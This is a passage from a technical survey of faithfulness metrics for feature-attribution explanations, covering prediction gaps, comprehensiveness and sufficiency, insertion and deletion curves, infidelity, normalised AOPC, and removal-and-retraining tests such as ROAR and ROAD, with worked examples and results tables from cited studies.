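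$$\mathrm{PGI}(k) = \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\,\big|f(x) - f(x + \varepsilon_{S_k})\big|,$$

where $\varepsilon_{S_k}$ is Gaussian noise on the features in $S_k$ and zero elsewhere. Larger is better. As *Accurate estimation of feature importance faithfulness for tree models* (2024) explains, one can compute the gap for a single set of important features or average it over many.

PGI's result depends heavily on the width of the noise. In the relu version of OR from the first section, where the inputs can vary continuously, adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to $x_3$ moves the score by 0.024 on average. Adding the same noise to $x_1$ and $x_2$ together has almost no effect, because their sum would have to fall from 2 to below 1, about seven standard deviations. Removing those two features, however, lowers the score by 0.6. With narrow noise, PGI is therefore close to a test of the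 gradient, and like the gradient it misses the effect of saturated features.

Adding noise to a word makes little sense, so *In-Context Explainers* (2023) deletes words instead. This turns PGI into the absolute value of comprehensiveness.

### Keeping only the top features

DeYoung and colleagues pair comprehensiveness with *sufficiency*, which measures how much of the score is lost when the model sees nothing but the top features:

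$$\mathrm{suff}(k) = f(x) - f(x^{S_k}).$$

Lower sufficiency values are better, despite the name. Keeping only $x_1$ leaves a score of 0.6, a loss of 0.3, while keeping only $x_3$ leaves 0.3, a loss of 0.6. At $k=1$, $x_1$ is therefore the better choice by sufficiency, while $x_3$ is better by comprehensiveness.

The ranking of real explainers can also depend on the metric. On film reviews, DeYoung and colleagues found that gradients did slightly better than attention weights on comprehensiveness (0.142 against 0.129, where higher is better) but slightly worse on sufficiency (0.112 against 0.097, where lower is better). LIME did best on both, with 0.187 and 0.093, and random scores did far worse, with 0.058 and 0.330.

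The *insertion curve* of Petsiuk and colleagues extends sufficiency to every $k$. The test starts with all features removed, restores them from most to least important, and averages the score over the steps. A higher average is better. A related procedure removes the least relevant features first (LeRF), so a good ranking keeps the score high for as long as possible. If both procedures replace removed features in the same way, they produce the same curve in opposite directions, because removing all but the top $k$ features is the same as restoring the top $k$.

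Petsiuk and colleagues used different replacements for deletion and insertion. For deletion, they painted pixels a constant colour, since a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred patch from its surroundings. For insertion, they started from a blurred copy of the image, because restoring an oval region on a plain canvas creates sharp edges that could make the classifier predict a balloon, and a blurred canvas reduces such edges. Both choices are sensible, but they mean that an explainer's deletion and insertion scores define a missing pixel differently.

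The counterpart of PGI is the *prediction gap on unimportant features* (PGU), which perturbs everything outside the top-k set:

$$\mathrm{PGU}(k) = \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\,\big|f(x) - f(x + \varepsilon_{N \setminus S_k})\big|,$$

where $N$ is the set of all features. Lower is better.

Some benchmarks combine the two directions into the *area between the perturbation curves* (ABPC), the average gap between the LeRF and MoRF curves. In *M4*, Li, Du and colleagues (2023) measured MoRF and ABPC on ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. Their table includes Grad-CAM, which produces a coarse heatmap from the activations and gradients of a late layer.

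| Explainer | MoRF (average drop) | ABPC | LeRF (average drop) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pixels | 0.599 | 0.008 | 0.591 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.628 | 0.424 | 0.204 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.709 | 0.377 | 0.332 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.701 | 0.369 | 0.332 |

The last column is the difference between the other two. Grad-CAM looks hardly better than random on MoRF alone, but it comes first on ABPC because it is by far the best at finding pixels the model can do without. It is only average at finding the pixels whose loss hurts the prediction most. The random row also shows why a MoRF score needs a point of comparison. An average drop of 0.6 is not impressive by itself, because scattering masked pixels over a photo ruins the prediction whichever pixels they are.

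Masking inputs can cause wrong predictions in other ways too. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) show a brain scan that a classifier relabelled "healthy" after they masked irrelevant areas but left the tumour visible.

### Predicting the size of each change

The tests so far use only the order of the features. An explainer could multiply its top attribution by 100 and get the same result. *Infidelity*, from Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, uses the numbers themselves:

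$$\mathrm{INFD} = \mathbb{E}_{I}\Big[\big(I^{\top}\phi - [f(x) - f(x - I)]\big)^2\Big].$$

Here $I$ is a random change to the input. The product $I^{\top}\phi$ is the drop that the attributions predict, and the square bracket holds the drop that occurs. A lower score is better. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) points out that tests of this kind require features with small attributions to have small effects and features with large attributions to have large ones.

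The user chooses the distribution of $I$, and that choice largely decides the winner. In the example, occlusion gives attributions of $(0, 0, 0.3)$, while Shapley values and Integrated Gradients both give $(0.3, 0.3, 0.3)$. Their infidelity depends on how many features go at once:

| Features removed at a time | Occlusion | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0 | 0.06 |
| Two | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| All three | 0.36 | 0 |

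Yeh and colleagues prove the general pattern. For each of several kinds of change, they work out which attributions have the lowest infidelity:

- for a tiny change to one feature, the gradient;
- for the removal of one feature, occlusion;
- for the removal of everything, any method that satisfies completeness;
- for random subsets drawn with Kernel SHAP's weights, Shapley values.

Infidelity is therefore useful for stating what an explainer is meant to do, but poorly suited to choosing between explainers with different aims. If a benchmark removes one feature at a time, occlusion with the same reference value always ranks first. Removing all the features at once is an even weaker test. Sarpong and Commey list it as a separate faithfulness metric and note that methods with completeness pass trivially. An explainer that assigned all 0.9 to $x_1$ would also pass.

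The formula multiplies each attribution by the change in the feature, so attributions must be per unit of change, like slopes. Attributions that are already contributions must first be divided by the feature's distance from the reference. In the earlier example of the 40-year-old applicant, gradient times input gave age an attribution of 4, which is exactly the drop when age goes to zero. Using that 4 in the formula without first dividing it by 40 would give a predicted drop of $40 \times 4 = 160$.

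*Faithfulness correlation*, which Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, define, asks for less. It takes random subsets $S$ of a fixed size $n$ and correlates the summed attributions with the drops:

$$\operatorname*{corr}_{|S|=n}\Big(\sum_{i \in S}\phi_i,\; f(x) - f(x^{\setminus S})\Big).$$

A correlation ignores scale, so attributions that are all ten times too large still get a perfect score. However, the score depends on the subset size. For subsets of one feature, the drops in the example are 0, 0 and 0.3, and occlusion's attributions correlate with them at 1. For subsets of two, the drop is 0.6 for $\{x_1,x_2\}$ and 0.3 for each of the other two pairs, while occlusion's attributions sum to 0 for $\{x_1,x_2\}$ and 0.3 for each of the others, so the correlation is $-1$.

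No other explainer would do better on this model, because any correlation its attributions have at size one is reversed at size two. Removing $x_3$ does the most damage when one feature is removed, but when two are removed, the most damaging pair is the one that leaves $x_3$ in place. Shapley values have no correlation at either size, because their sums are equal within each size.

*Sensitivity-n*, an older and stricter test, has the same difficulty. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*. It requires the attributions of any $n$ features to add up to the drop in the model's output when those features are removed. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, point out that no attributions for a plain OR of two features can meet this requirement for both $n=1$ and $n=2$,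 because each attribution would have to be 0 while the two summed to 1.

### Redundant features

These examples all cause trouble because $x_1$ and $x_2$ are *redundant*, meaning that either can substitute for the other. At $k=1$, comprehensiveness is the same as occlusion of the top feature, so it rates both as worthless. Sufficiency rates either as the best single feature, because keeping one of them preserves most of the score. Both results describe the model correctly. If the model used an AND instead of the OR, comprehensiveness would rate either as the best single feature, and sufficiency would rate both as worthless.

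Averaging over every $k$ may not resolve the problem. The table gives the scores for three rankings, averaged over the three steps after the start.

| Ranking | Score after removing the top 1, 2, 3 | Deletion average (lower is better) | Score with only the top 1, 2, 3 | Insertion average (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1, x_2, x_3$ | 0.9, 0.3, 0 | 0.4 | 0.6, 0.6, 0.9 | 0.7 |
| $x_3, x_1, x_2$ | 0.6, 0.6, 0 | 0.4 | 0.3, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.7 |
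| $x_1, x_3, x_2$ | 0.9, 0.6, 0 | 0.5 | 0.6, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.8 |

The first two rankings tie overall on both curves, although they disagree about which feature comes first and which comes last, because their differences at $k=1$ and $k=2$ cancel out. On deletion, the second ranking does better at $k=1$, and the first does better at $k=2$, when removing the remaining feature of the redundant pair lowers its score from 0.9 to 0.3. On insertion, the first does better at $k=1$ and the second at $k=2$.

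The third ranking is the worst possible on deletion and the best possible on insertion. It puts one of the redundant features first, then $x_3$, and the other redundant feature last. This ranking is better for finding the shortest list of features that accounts for the prediction, since $x_1$ and $x_3$ alone reproduce the full score. Someone who wants to know what would have to change to lower the score should prefer the first ranking, because removing $x_1$ and $x_2$ lowers it as much as any two removals can.

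The first two rankings are optimal on deletion but score worse on insertion than a random ranking of the three features, which averages 0.73. ABPC doesn't help choose between rankings either, because it is exactly 0 for every ranking of these features.

Deletion scores can also depend on how the program breaks ties between features. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients give all three features 0.3, so the tie-breaking rule determines the order in which the features are removed. Depending on the rule, the two methods can get either the best deletion score or the worst.

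### How many features to remove

When a test uses a single $k$, the choice of $k$ can decide the result. In the example, the best single feature on comprehensiveness is $x_3$, but the best pair is $x_1$ and $x_2$. No ranking can be best at both $k=1$ and $k=2$, because a ranking's top two features must include its top one.

DeYoung and colleagues set $k$ for each dataset to the average length of the passages that people marked as evidence. This makes scores from different explainers comparable, but it brings human judgement into a test of what the model does. If the model relies on three words and people typically mark thirty, most of the words the test removes are ones the model doesn't rely on. They also report an average over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens (words or pieces of words), which avoids a single cutoff and gives most of the weight to the top-ranked tokens.

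Averaging over the whole ranking has a different weakness on long inputs. Suppose a model uses only 5 of the 200 words in a review. A ranking that puts those five anywhere in the first 20 places reaches the full drop by step 20 and stays there, so it gets at least 90% of the highest conceivable score. An explainer that ranks the five words first therefore scores only slightly higher than one that mixes them with fifteen irrelevant words. Edin and colleagues suspect that this is why their correction for differences between models, described below, changed results less on long texts than on short ones. Samek and colleagues avoided the problem by stopping after 100 squares, reasoning that the order of irrelevant regions does not matter.

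Newer software sometimes drops the cutoff. *EvalxNLP* (Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) uses "soft" versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which randomly blank out part of each token's representation instead of deleting whole tokens. More important tokens keep more of their representation in the soft sufficiency test and lose more in the soft comprehensiveness test. Dhaini and colleagues used the soft versions because earlier work had found that removing tokens completely measures faithfulness inaccurately. The soft tests also use the sizes of the attributions, so rescaling an explainer's output can change its result even when its ranking stays the same.

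### Positive and negative attributions

Comprehensiveness, AOPC and the deletion curve give better results for larger drops in the model's score, so they suit rankings by signed value. For example, in a linear model with all features at 1 and the previous section's attributions of 5, −4 and 1 as weights, removing the top two features by signed value, $x_1$ and $x_3$, lowers the score by 6. Removing the top two by absolute size, $x_1$ and $x_2$, lowers it by only 1, because their effects nearly cancel. An explainer with perfect attributions therefore gets a poor result if the benchmark ranks features by absolute size.

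Measuring the absolute change does not fix this, because the effects have already cancelled. But independent noise on $x_1$ and $x_2$ rarely cancels. With a standard deviation of 0.1, it changes the score by 0.51 on average, compared with 0.41 for noise on $x_1$ and $x_3$. PGI with noise therefore favours the ranking by size, while removal favours the ranking by sign, even though the model has no interactions.

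The treatment of signs may also have affected LRP's early success. Samek and colleagues built their gradient heatmaps from the size of the slope, which discards its direction, while LRP kept positive and negative evidence separate. Their test counted only drops in the score, but following the gradient heatmaps could mean removing evidence against the predicted class early on. They acknowledge that gradients address a slightly different question, so LRP's lead partly reflects the choice of question.

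Sufficiency scores are also hard to interpret when they are negative. On a dataset of yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages, DeYoung and colleagues report a sufficiency of $-0.154$ for LIME, the lowest of the four methods and so nominally the best. The negative value means that the model was more confident with only the selected words than with the whole passage. If a sufficient explanation must reproduce the prediction, then 0 should be the best score and $-0.154$ counts as an error. PGU would treat it as one because it takes the absolute value.

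### Comparing scores across models

Removal scores also depend on the model, even when the explanations are perfect. Edin and colleagues show this with two linear models of four features, all set to 1. The first model has weights $(0.2, 0.3, 0.1, 0.4)$ and the second has $(0, 0.1, 0.7, 0.2)$, so both output 1. The correct attributions are the weights. When features are removed one at a time, from largest weight to smallest, the average drop in output is 0.75 for the first model and 0.90 for the second. The second model scores higher only because it puts most of its weight on one feature, so most of the drop comes at the first step.

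Interactions can have a larger effect. Edin and colleagues compare $0.7\,\mathrm{OR}(x_1,x_2) + 0.3\,\mathrm{OR}(x_3,x_4)$ with the same formula using AND. Across all possible rankings, the average drop lies between 0.325 and 0.6 for the OR model and between 0.65 and 0.925 for the AND model. Even the worst possible explanation of the AND model therefore scores higher than the best possible explanation of the OR model.

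The highest achievable score varies just as widely between trained networks. On short restaurant and business reviews, it averaged about 0.3 for one language model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be close to perfect for the first model but poor for the second. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies in leading machine-learning venues that compared raw scores across models, some to argue that a new training method makes models easier to explain.

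Their remedy is to rescale each score by the worst and best that any ranking could achieve for that model and input:

$$\mathrm{NAOPC} = \frac{\mathrm{AOPC} - \mathrm{AOPC}_{\min}}{\mathrm{AOPC}_{\max} - \mathrm{AOPC}_{\min}}.$$

A value of 1 means no ranking does better on this test, and 0 means none does worse. In the three-feature example, the average drop can only range from 0.4 to 0.5. The rankings $(x_1,x_2,x_3)$ and $(x_3,x_1,x_2)$ get 1, and $(x_1,x_3,x_2)$ gets 0. If every ranking scores the same, as for a linear model with equal weights and features, the formula becomes zero divided by zero.

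Finding the two limits takes the most computation. Edin and colleagues' exact version goes through all $N!$ orders in which $N$ features can be removed, which is 479 million for 12 features. Storing the results cuts the number of model runs to 4,096, because the order of removal doesn't affect the masked input and 12 features allow only that many masked inputs. For longer texts, they use beam search, which builds rankings one feature at a time and keeps only the $B$ most promising at each step. This takes about $BN^2$ model runs. With $B=5$, a text of 512 tokens took around ten minutes on one A100 graphics processor.

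Beam search can miss the best ranking when features are redundant. If we lower the weight of $x_3$ in the example from 0.3 to 0.1, a search for the largest drops with $B=1$ starts with $x_3$, because it is the only feature whose removal has any immediate effect. The resulting ranking gives an average drop of 0.30, while starting with $x_1$ and $x_2$ would have given 0.43. Edin and colleagues suspect that something similar explains why models trained to classify news articles needed a beam of 1,000.

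They tested eight explainers on twelve language models and used Kendall's rank correlation to compare the rankings before and after normalisation. For rankings of models, the correlation ranged from 0.25 to 1.0 across datasets and metrics, so some conclusions about which model has the more faithful explanations would change substantially. For rankings of explainers, it ranged from 0.81 to 0.99.

Edin and colleagues conclude that normalisation is unnecessary for comparing explainers on one model, though they caution that they tested too few models and tasks to rule out exceptions. Normalisation rescales the scores, so it cannot change the order of explainers on a single input, but it can change their order across many inputs because it gives more weight to those where the best and worst rankings have similar scores. A correlation of 0.81 means that the order of some explainers did change.

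Normalisation also doesn't change the test itself, because the search for the best ranking uses the same masked inputs as the original score. The search may therefore find a ranking that scores best by confusing the model rather than by removing what the model relied on. A faithful explanation would then get a low normalised score because it scores worse than that ranking.

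## Can removal tests be trusted when they feed the model unnatural inputs?

The altered inputs in a removal test are often unlike anything in the training data. If the score falls after a tester blacks out part of a photo, the model may have lost evidence it was using, or it may just handle photos with black patches badly.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large the second effect can be on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photos. Replacing a random 90% of each photo's pixels with the average colour cut a network's accuracy from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on photos altered in the same way reached 63.53% on such photos. The altered photos therefore still contained most of the information needed to name the object, but the original network couldn't use it in that form.

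Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, reply that for a single trained model the cause of the drop isn't ambiguous, because changing the features changed the prediction. They argue that the problem is instead that the size of the drop depends partly on the model's random starting weights and training settings. Suppose someone trains a language model to label single words as positive or negative, and measures a word's importance by swapping it for a special mask token. Every importance is then $f(\text{word}) - f(\text{mask})$. The mask token never occurs in the sentiment data, so $f(\text{mask})$ depends largely on those weights and settings. A new random seed could shift every importance, even if the model learned the same thing about every word. People expect an attribution to reflect what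 the model learned, so this seems the better statement of the problem.

### Features that match the reference value

A removal test that replaces features with a reference value cannot measure the importance of a feature that already has that value. For example, if the test paints pixels black, an explanation that correctly ranks a black dog's pixels first gains nothing from its first steps, because they leave the image unchanged. Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues (2020) point out in *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis* that black replacement favours bright pixels, and that explanations optimised for such tests often omit dark objects.

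An explainer that uses the same reference as the test also has an advantage. On a linear model, Integrated Gradients gives each feature an attribution equal to the drop in score when that feature is set to the reference. Take $f = 2x_1 + x_2$ for two pixels with brightness 0.6 and 0.9. Painting them black (0) lowers the score by 1.2 and 0.9 respectively, so $x_1$ should be removed first. Painting them mid-grey (0.5) lowers it by 0.2 and 0.4, so $x_2$ should be removed first. Integrated Gradients with a black reference therefore scores better on the black test than on the grey one, though its attributions are correct for its own reference.

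In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) prove that gradient times input, occlusion and Integrated Gradients with a zero reference achieve the best possible deletion score on a linear model when removed features are set to zero. When the test instead adds random noise between 0 and 1 to each feature, they conclude that the plain gradient and SmoothGrad are best.

The second result has a sign error. This noise is positive on average, so it raises the score wherever the weight is positive. The quickest way to lower the score is therefore to start with the most negative weights, which is the reverse of the gradient's order. The broader point still holds, because the ideal order under noise depends only on the weights, while under zero replacement it also depends on the pixel values.

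### Eleven replacements on real networks

Picard and colleagues then ran more than 15 explainers on ResNet-50 with over 2,000 ImageNet photos. They tried 11 replacements, including noise, constant colours, local averages, shuffled pixels and images with some frequencies removed. The deletion ranking changed so much between replacements that a researcher could choose one that favoured a preferred explainer. Deletion was just as unreliable on a vision transformer, a newer type of network.

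Insertion rankings were much more stable, at least on ResNet-50, but this stability came from a flaw in the test. Insertion starts with every pixel replaced, so it favours explainers that quickly bring the image back to something the network can process. Picard and colleagues measured how unusual an image was by its distance, inside the network, from the nearest training image. On average, 80% of the insertion score came from highly unusual images, while most of the deletion score came from images still close to the training data. Subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score, which is close to the ABPC measure of the previous section, did not help, because the resulting ranking also changed when tested across 10 replacements and 12 explainers.

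A generative model can fill the removed part of an image with realistic content, but this can restore the evidence the test was meant to remove. Picard and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. When the test removes the snow, the generative model paints in new snow, and when the test removes the dog, the generative model adds even more snow. Realistic replacements therefore work only if the classifier ignores the background, and an explanation is partly meant to show whether it does.

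Among the fixed replacements, those that removed more information also made the images more unusual. Picard and colleagues propose optimising a separate replacement image for each network, so that the network's last layer receives only zeros. This gave a better trade-off, but the replacement is optimised only as a complete image, so a patch of it pasted into a photo may still carry information.

### Adversarial replacement

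An adversarial change is a small change to an input, chosen to make the model fail. Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues had proposed using such changes instead of removal, by measuring how small a change to the top-ranked features is enough to flip the prediction. Hsieh, Fang and Wei (2026), in *AIM*, turn the idea into a replacement for ordinary removal tests:

1. Alter the whole input in ten steps that increase the model's error, keeping each feature within a fixed distance of its original value.
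2. Choose that distance so that the fully altered inputs bring the model's accuracy down to about chance.
3. Copy the altered values into only the top-ranked features, and separately into only the bottom-ranked ones, for up to 50% of the features.
4. Average the gap between the two accuracies and divide it by the total drop in accuracy. A larger gap is better.

They compared this with zero replacement and interpolation on nine datasets of images, audio and EEG (recordings of the brain's electrical activity). The table shows which explainer came first under each replacement, followed by the gap for a random ranking, which should be 0.

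| Features | Zero | Interpolation | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image regions | Grad-CAM; −0.001 | Grad-CAM; 0.022 | SmoothGrad-CAM++; 0.000 |
| Audio, waveform | Integrated Gradients, absolute; 0.003 | Integrated Gradients, absolute; 0.006 | Gradient, absolute; 0.003 |
| Audio, spectrogram | SmoothGrad; 0.002 | Gradient; 0.088 | SmoothGrad, absolute; 0.001 |
| EEG, channels | Integrated Gradients; 0.046 | Integrated Gradients; 0.005 | SmoothGrad, squared; 0.001 |
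| EEG, time windows | Integrated Gradients; 0.126 | Gradient times input, absolute; 0.006 | SmoothGrad, squared; 0.003 |
| EEG, frequencies | SmoothGrad; 0.069 | SmoothGrad; 0.002 | Gradient; 0.003 |

No explainer scores best across a whole row. Some differences are too small to matter. On images, for example, the adversarial test put SmoothGrad-CAM++, a relative of Grad-CAM, ahead of Grad-CAM by 0.538 to 0.533, with standard deviations around 0.1. On spectrograms, which show sound by time and frequency, the tests disagree sharply. Signed gradients scored 0.657 with interpolation, the best result of all, but 0.003 with adversarial replacement, about the same as random.

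Hsieh, Fang and Wei argue that adversarial replacement introduces less bias, because the random ranking never scored above 0.003. They also checked whether explainers ranked the same when the top features were altered first as when the bottom features were. Adversarial replacement had the highest agreement between the two orders in 30 of 48 configurations, interpolation in 10 and replacement with zeros in 8. But on ImageNet, interpolation did better for all three networks, and replacement with zeros gave partly opposite rankings for the two orders, with correlations from −0.31 to −0.62.

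A test can treat random rankings correctly and still favour some explainers. In a linear model, the most harmful change within a distance $\varepsilon$ moves each feature against the sign of its weight and lowers the score by $\varepsilon|w_i|$. The ideal ranking therefore orders features by absolute gradient, regardless of their values. This fits the table, where four of the six adversarial winners are absolute or squared gradients. Adversarial replacement seems better suited to testing which features the model is most sensitive to than to testing how much each one contributed.

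None of these replacements is neutral. If an explainer ranks first under only one of them, its rank may reflect the choice of replacement more than the quality of its explanations.

### Remove and retrain

Hooker and colleagues' remedy is to make the altered inputs normal for the model. Their test, *remove and retrain* (ROAR), works like this:

1. Train a model and compute attributions for every training and test image.
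2. In each image, replace the top-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels with the average colour.
3. For each percentage, train new models from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure their accuracy on the altered test images. The lower it is, the better the explainer did.

Hooker and colleagues trained five networks per setting on each of three image collections. Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation (a gradient variant that blocks negative signals) did worse than choosing pixels to remove at random. Ordinary SmoothGrad didn't help. SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the noisy gradients before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance, did far better than random.

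The main objection is that the retrained model is not the model being explained. *GANMEX* (2020) notes that ROAR measures which features are important in the dataset more than which are important to one particular model. If the husky classifier relies on snow and an explainer correctly marks the snow, a network retrained without the snow can learn to recognise the dog instead. Accuracy then stays high, and the correct explanation gets a bad score.

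Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that retraining changes the model, but argue that if accuracy drops, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model too. That is plausible when the two models learn similar things, but it isn't guaranteed. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) constructs a case where it fails. The label copies the first of two coin flips, and the explainer marks whichever flip its model uses. A rule that ignores the explainer and always removes the first flip gets a better ROAR score because it always destroys the label information, even though the rule contains no information about the model.

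Hooker and colleagues' validation experiment has a similar problem. They generated data with 16 features, only 4 of which were informative about the label, and tested a ranking that put the other 12 first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as those 12 were removed, but with retraining it held until 75% of the features were gone and only the 4 informative ones were left. They take this as proof that retraining gives the right answer.

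But all 16 features also shared a noise term roughly ten times as large as the signal. A least-squares model, the type used in this experiment, gives the 12 "uninformative" features non-zero weights because they help it cancel the noise in the other 4. ROAR correctly identified which features carry information about the label, and the test without retraining correctly showed that the original model also relied on the other 12.

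ROAR also takes a lot of compute. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) used it to compare 8 explainers at 5 removal levels with 3 runs each, for a total of 120 training runs, and had to leave out ImageNet because of the compute required.

### Masks that give away the label

Retraining creates another problem, because the new model can learn from the positions of the missing pixels. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) warned of this. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, illustrate this *label leakage* with a model that decides whether an object is on the left or the right. A good explainer marks the object, so removing the marked pixels leaves a hole on the same side. A retrained model can infer the side from the hole, so its accuracy doesn't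 fall and ROAR gives the explainer a bad score.

They separate the two sources of information with an identity:

$$I(x';C) = I(C;x' \mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M \mid x').$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another, $x'$ is the altered image, $C$ the class and $M$ the mask. The left side largely determines the accuracy that a retrained model can reach. The first term on the right is what the remaining pixel values reveal about the class, which is what the test should measure. The second is what the mask reveals about the class, and the third is what the mask would still add once the altered image is known. If every removed pixel has the same recognisable colour, the altered image shows exactly which pixels were removed. The third term is then zero, and the left side includes everything the mask reveals about the class.

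To see how much masks leak in practice, Rong and colleagues trained networks on the masks alone, without pixel values. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes, networks trained on masks from a smoothed version of Integrated Gradients reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for full images.

Their alternative, *remove and debias* (ROAD), hides the holes and skips retraining:

1. Replace each removed pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours. The four direct neighbours get a weight of 1/6 each and the four diagonal ones 1/12. Where neighbours are also missing, solve for all of them together.
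2. Add a little random noise, so that a model can't recognise filled-in pixels by their smoothness.
3. Run the original model on the result.

When removed pixels were filled with a constant colour, removing the most relevant pixels first and removing the least relevant first gave unrelated rankings of eight explainers. The rank correlation was −0.01 with retraining and 0.01 without. Filling the pixels by interpolation instead raised these correlations to 0.61 and 0.58. Retraining then had little effect on the rankings. Those with and without it correlated at 0.84 when the most relevant pixels were removed first and 0.94 when the least relevant were. Testing one explainer took 33 seconds, compared with 3,903 seconds for ROAR.

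ROAD runs the original model, so it avoids both the computation needed for retraining and the objection that retraining tests a different model. The improved agreement between the two removal orders is weaker evidence in ROAD's favor. Rong and colleagues point out that an explainer may be especially good at finding irrelevant pixels, so perfect agreement might not be desirable.

### Redundant pixels and compact maps

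Neither test solves the problem of redundancy. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that ROAR may show no drop in accuracy until every copy of a piece of information is gone. They suggest testing several removal levels and looking for a sudden fall. This works if the copies form a small, distinct group, but in a photo nearly every pixel resembles its neighbours. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found that when Integrated Gradients, guided backpropagation or DeepSHAP (a Shapley-based method) chose which pixels to remove, accuracy on CIFAR-10 didn't drop until 70% of them were gone. The rankings may be bad, or they may be good but the removed pixels all had near-copies among those that remained.

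Redundancy favors explainers that mark compact areas, because removing a whole area also removes the copies of the information in each pixel. Song and colleagues demonstrated this with two pixel-removal methods that use no information about the model. On a bird photo dataset, retrained networks reached 71% accuracy when a random half of the pixels was removed, but only 28% when a single random rectangle of the same size was removed. With 90% of the pixels removed, accuracy was 62% and 5%, respectively.

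They then blurred the attribution maps of real explainers and a few simple controls. Blurring improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78 of 81. Interpolation probably contributes to the ROAD result. Adjacent pixels in CIFAR-10 correlate at 0.89, so ROAD restores an isolated pixel almost perfectly and hardly removes scattered pixels.

Song and colleagues argue that blurring can't add information about the model, because it uses only the map. Better scores after blurring are therefore no evidence that a map contains more information about the model. That is correct, but the higher score may still be deserved. Averaging several noisy measurements adds no information either, yet the average is a better estimate than any single measurement. Blurring may improve some rankings in the same way. The rectangle result is more convincing, since there was nothing to improve.

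The jaggedness of the maps accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy, depending on the dataset and removal level. Song and colleagues recommend reporting jaggedness alongside the score. Jaggedness may also explain part of the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which Hooker and colleagues noticed tended to remove whole objects.

### Training one model on random masks

A *surrogate evaluation model* keeps the idea of retraining but needs only one extra model for all explainers. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, use it as follows:

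1. Train a separate model to predict the label from inputs in which a random subset of features carries a special mask value.
2. For each explainer, keep only the top-ranked features of each test input and mask the rest.
3. Measure how much probability the surrogate gives to the true label, and average over every percentage of features kept.

If training succeeds perfectly, the surrogate's output for a masked input $x_S$ equals $P(y \mid x_S)$, the true probability of the label given only the visible features. The training masks are random, so their shapes contain no information about the label, and using them would not improve the surrogate's predictions.

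Redundancy among pixels remains a problem, but it now favors maps whose top-ranked pixels are scattered across the image, because a random tenth of the pixels is enough for 63.53% accuracy on ImageNet. When Hooker and colleagues retrained networks on only the top-ranked pixels, all the explainers they tested scored within a narrow range, which suggests that such tests do not distinguish well between explainers on images.

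Random masks cannot prevent another form of leakage, in which information from the label enters the explanation. Jethani and colleagues describe a hospital note that implies a 55% chance of readmission and contains the words "denies chest pain". An explainer given the outcome "readmitted" ranks "denies" low because the word counts against that outcome. The top-ranked words alone imply an 80% chance. If the patient was readmitted, the shortened note predicts the outcome better than the full one, and the explainer scores higher because it used the label. Jethani and colleagues show that giving the explainer the model's predicted class instead of the actual outcome prevents this on average, although the explanation can still make the predicted class look too certain.

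Hase and colleagues object to the surrogate, as others do to ROAR, because it may not show whether an explanation is faithful to the model people actually use. They instead train that model itself on masked inputs, by adding a copy of every training text that keeps its label but only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its tokens. Across six text datasets, this lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points. Of the remedies based on training, this seems the most satisfactory, because the test runs on the deployed model, which has already been trained on masked inputs. But the developer has to plan for it, so it doesn't help anyone who wants to explain a model already in use.

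### Correcting the model's output

For existing models, Sridhar and colleagues suggest a much smaller intervention. Their target is *missingness bias*, the tendency of masking to push predictions towards certain classes, as when the brain-scan classifier changed its answer to "healthy" with the tumour still visible. They measure it as

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q' \,\|\, q) = \sum_c q'_c \ln\frac{q'_c}{q_c},$$

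where $q_c$ is the share of intact inputs that the model assigns to class $c$, and $q'_c$ is the share of randomly masked inputs. If a model labels 50% of intact scans as tumours but only 10% of masked ones, the bias is 0.37.

Their method, MCal, leaves the model unchanged and applies a linear correction $Wz + b$ to its logits $z$. They fit a separate $W$ and $b$ for each masking rate so that the corrected prediction for a masked input matches the model's original prediction for the intact one. The fitting problem is convex, so standard training won't get stuck in a poor local solution.

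Sridhar and colleagues tested MCal on eight medical datasets of images, text and tables. On one image dataset, it reduced missingness bias from 0.170 to 0.009, while using the average colour instead of black reduced it only to 0.097. MCal often outperformed fine-tuning the whole model on masked inputs, but fine-tuning did best on brain scans. They conclude that missingness bias is often a superficial distortion of the output. Correcting the brain-scan model also improved the sufficiency scores of its LIME and SHAP explanations.

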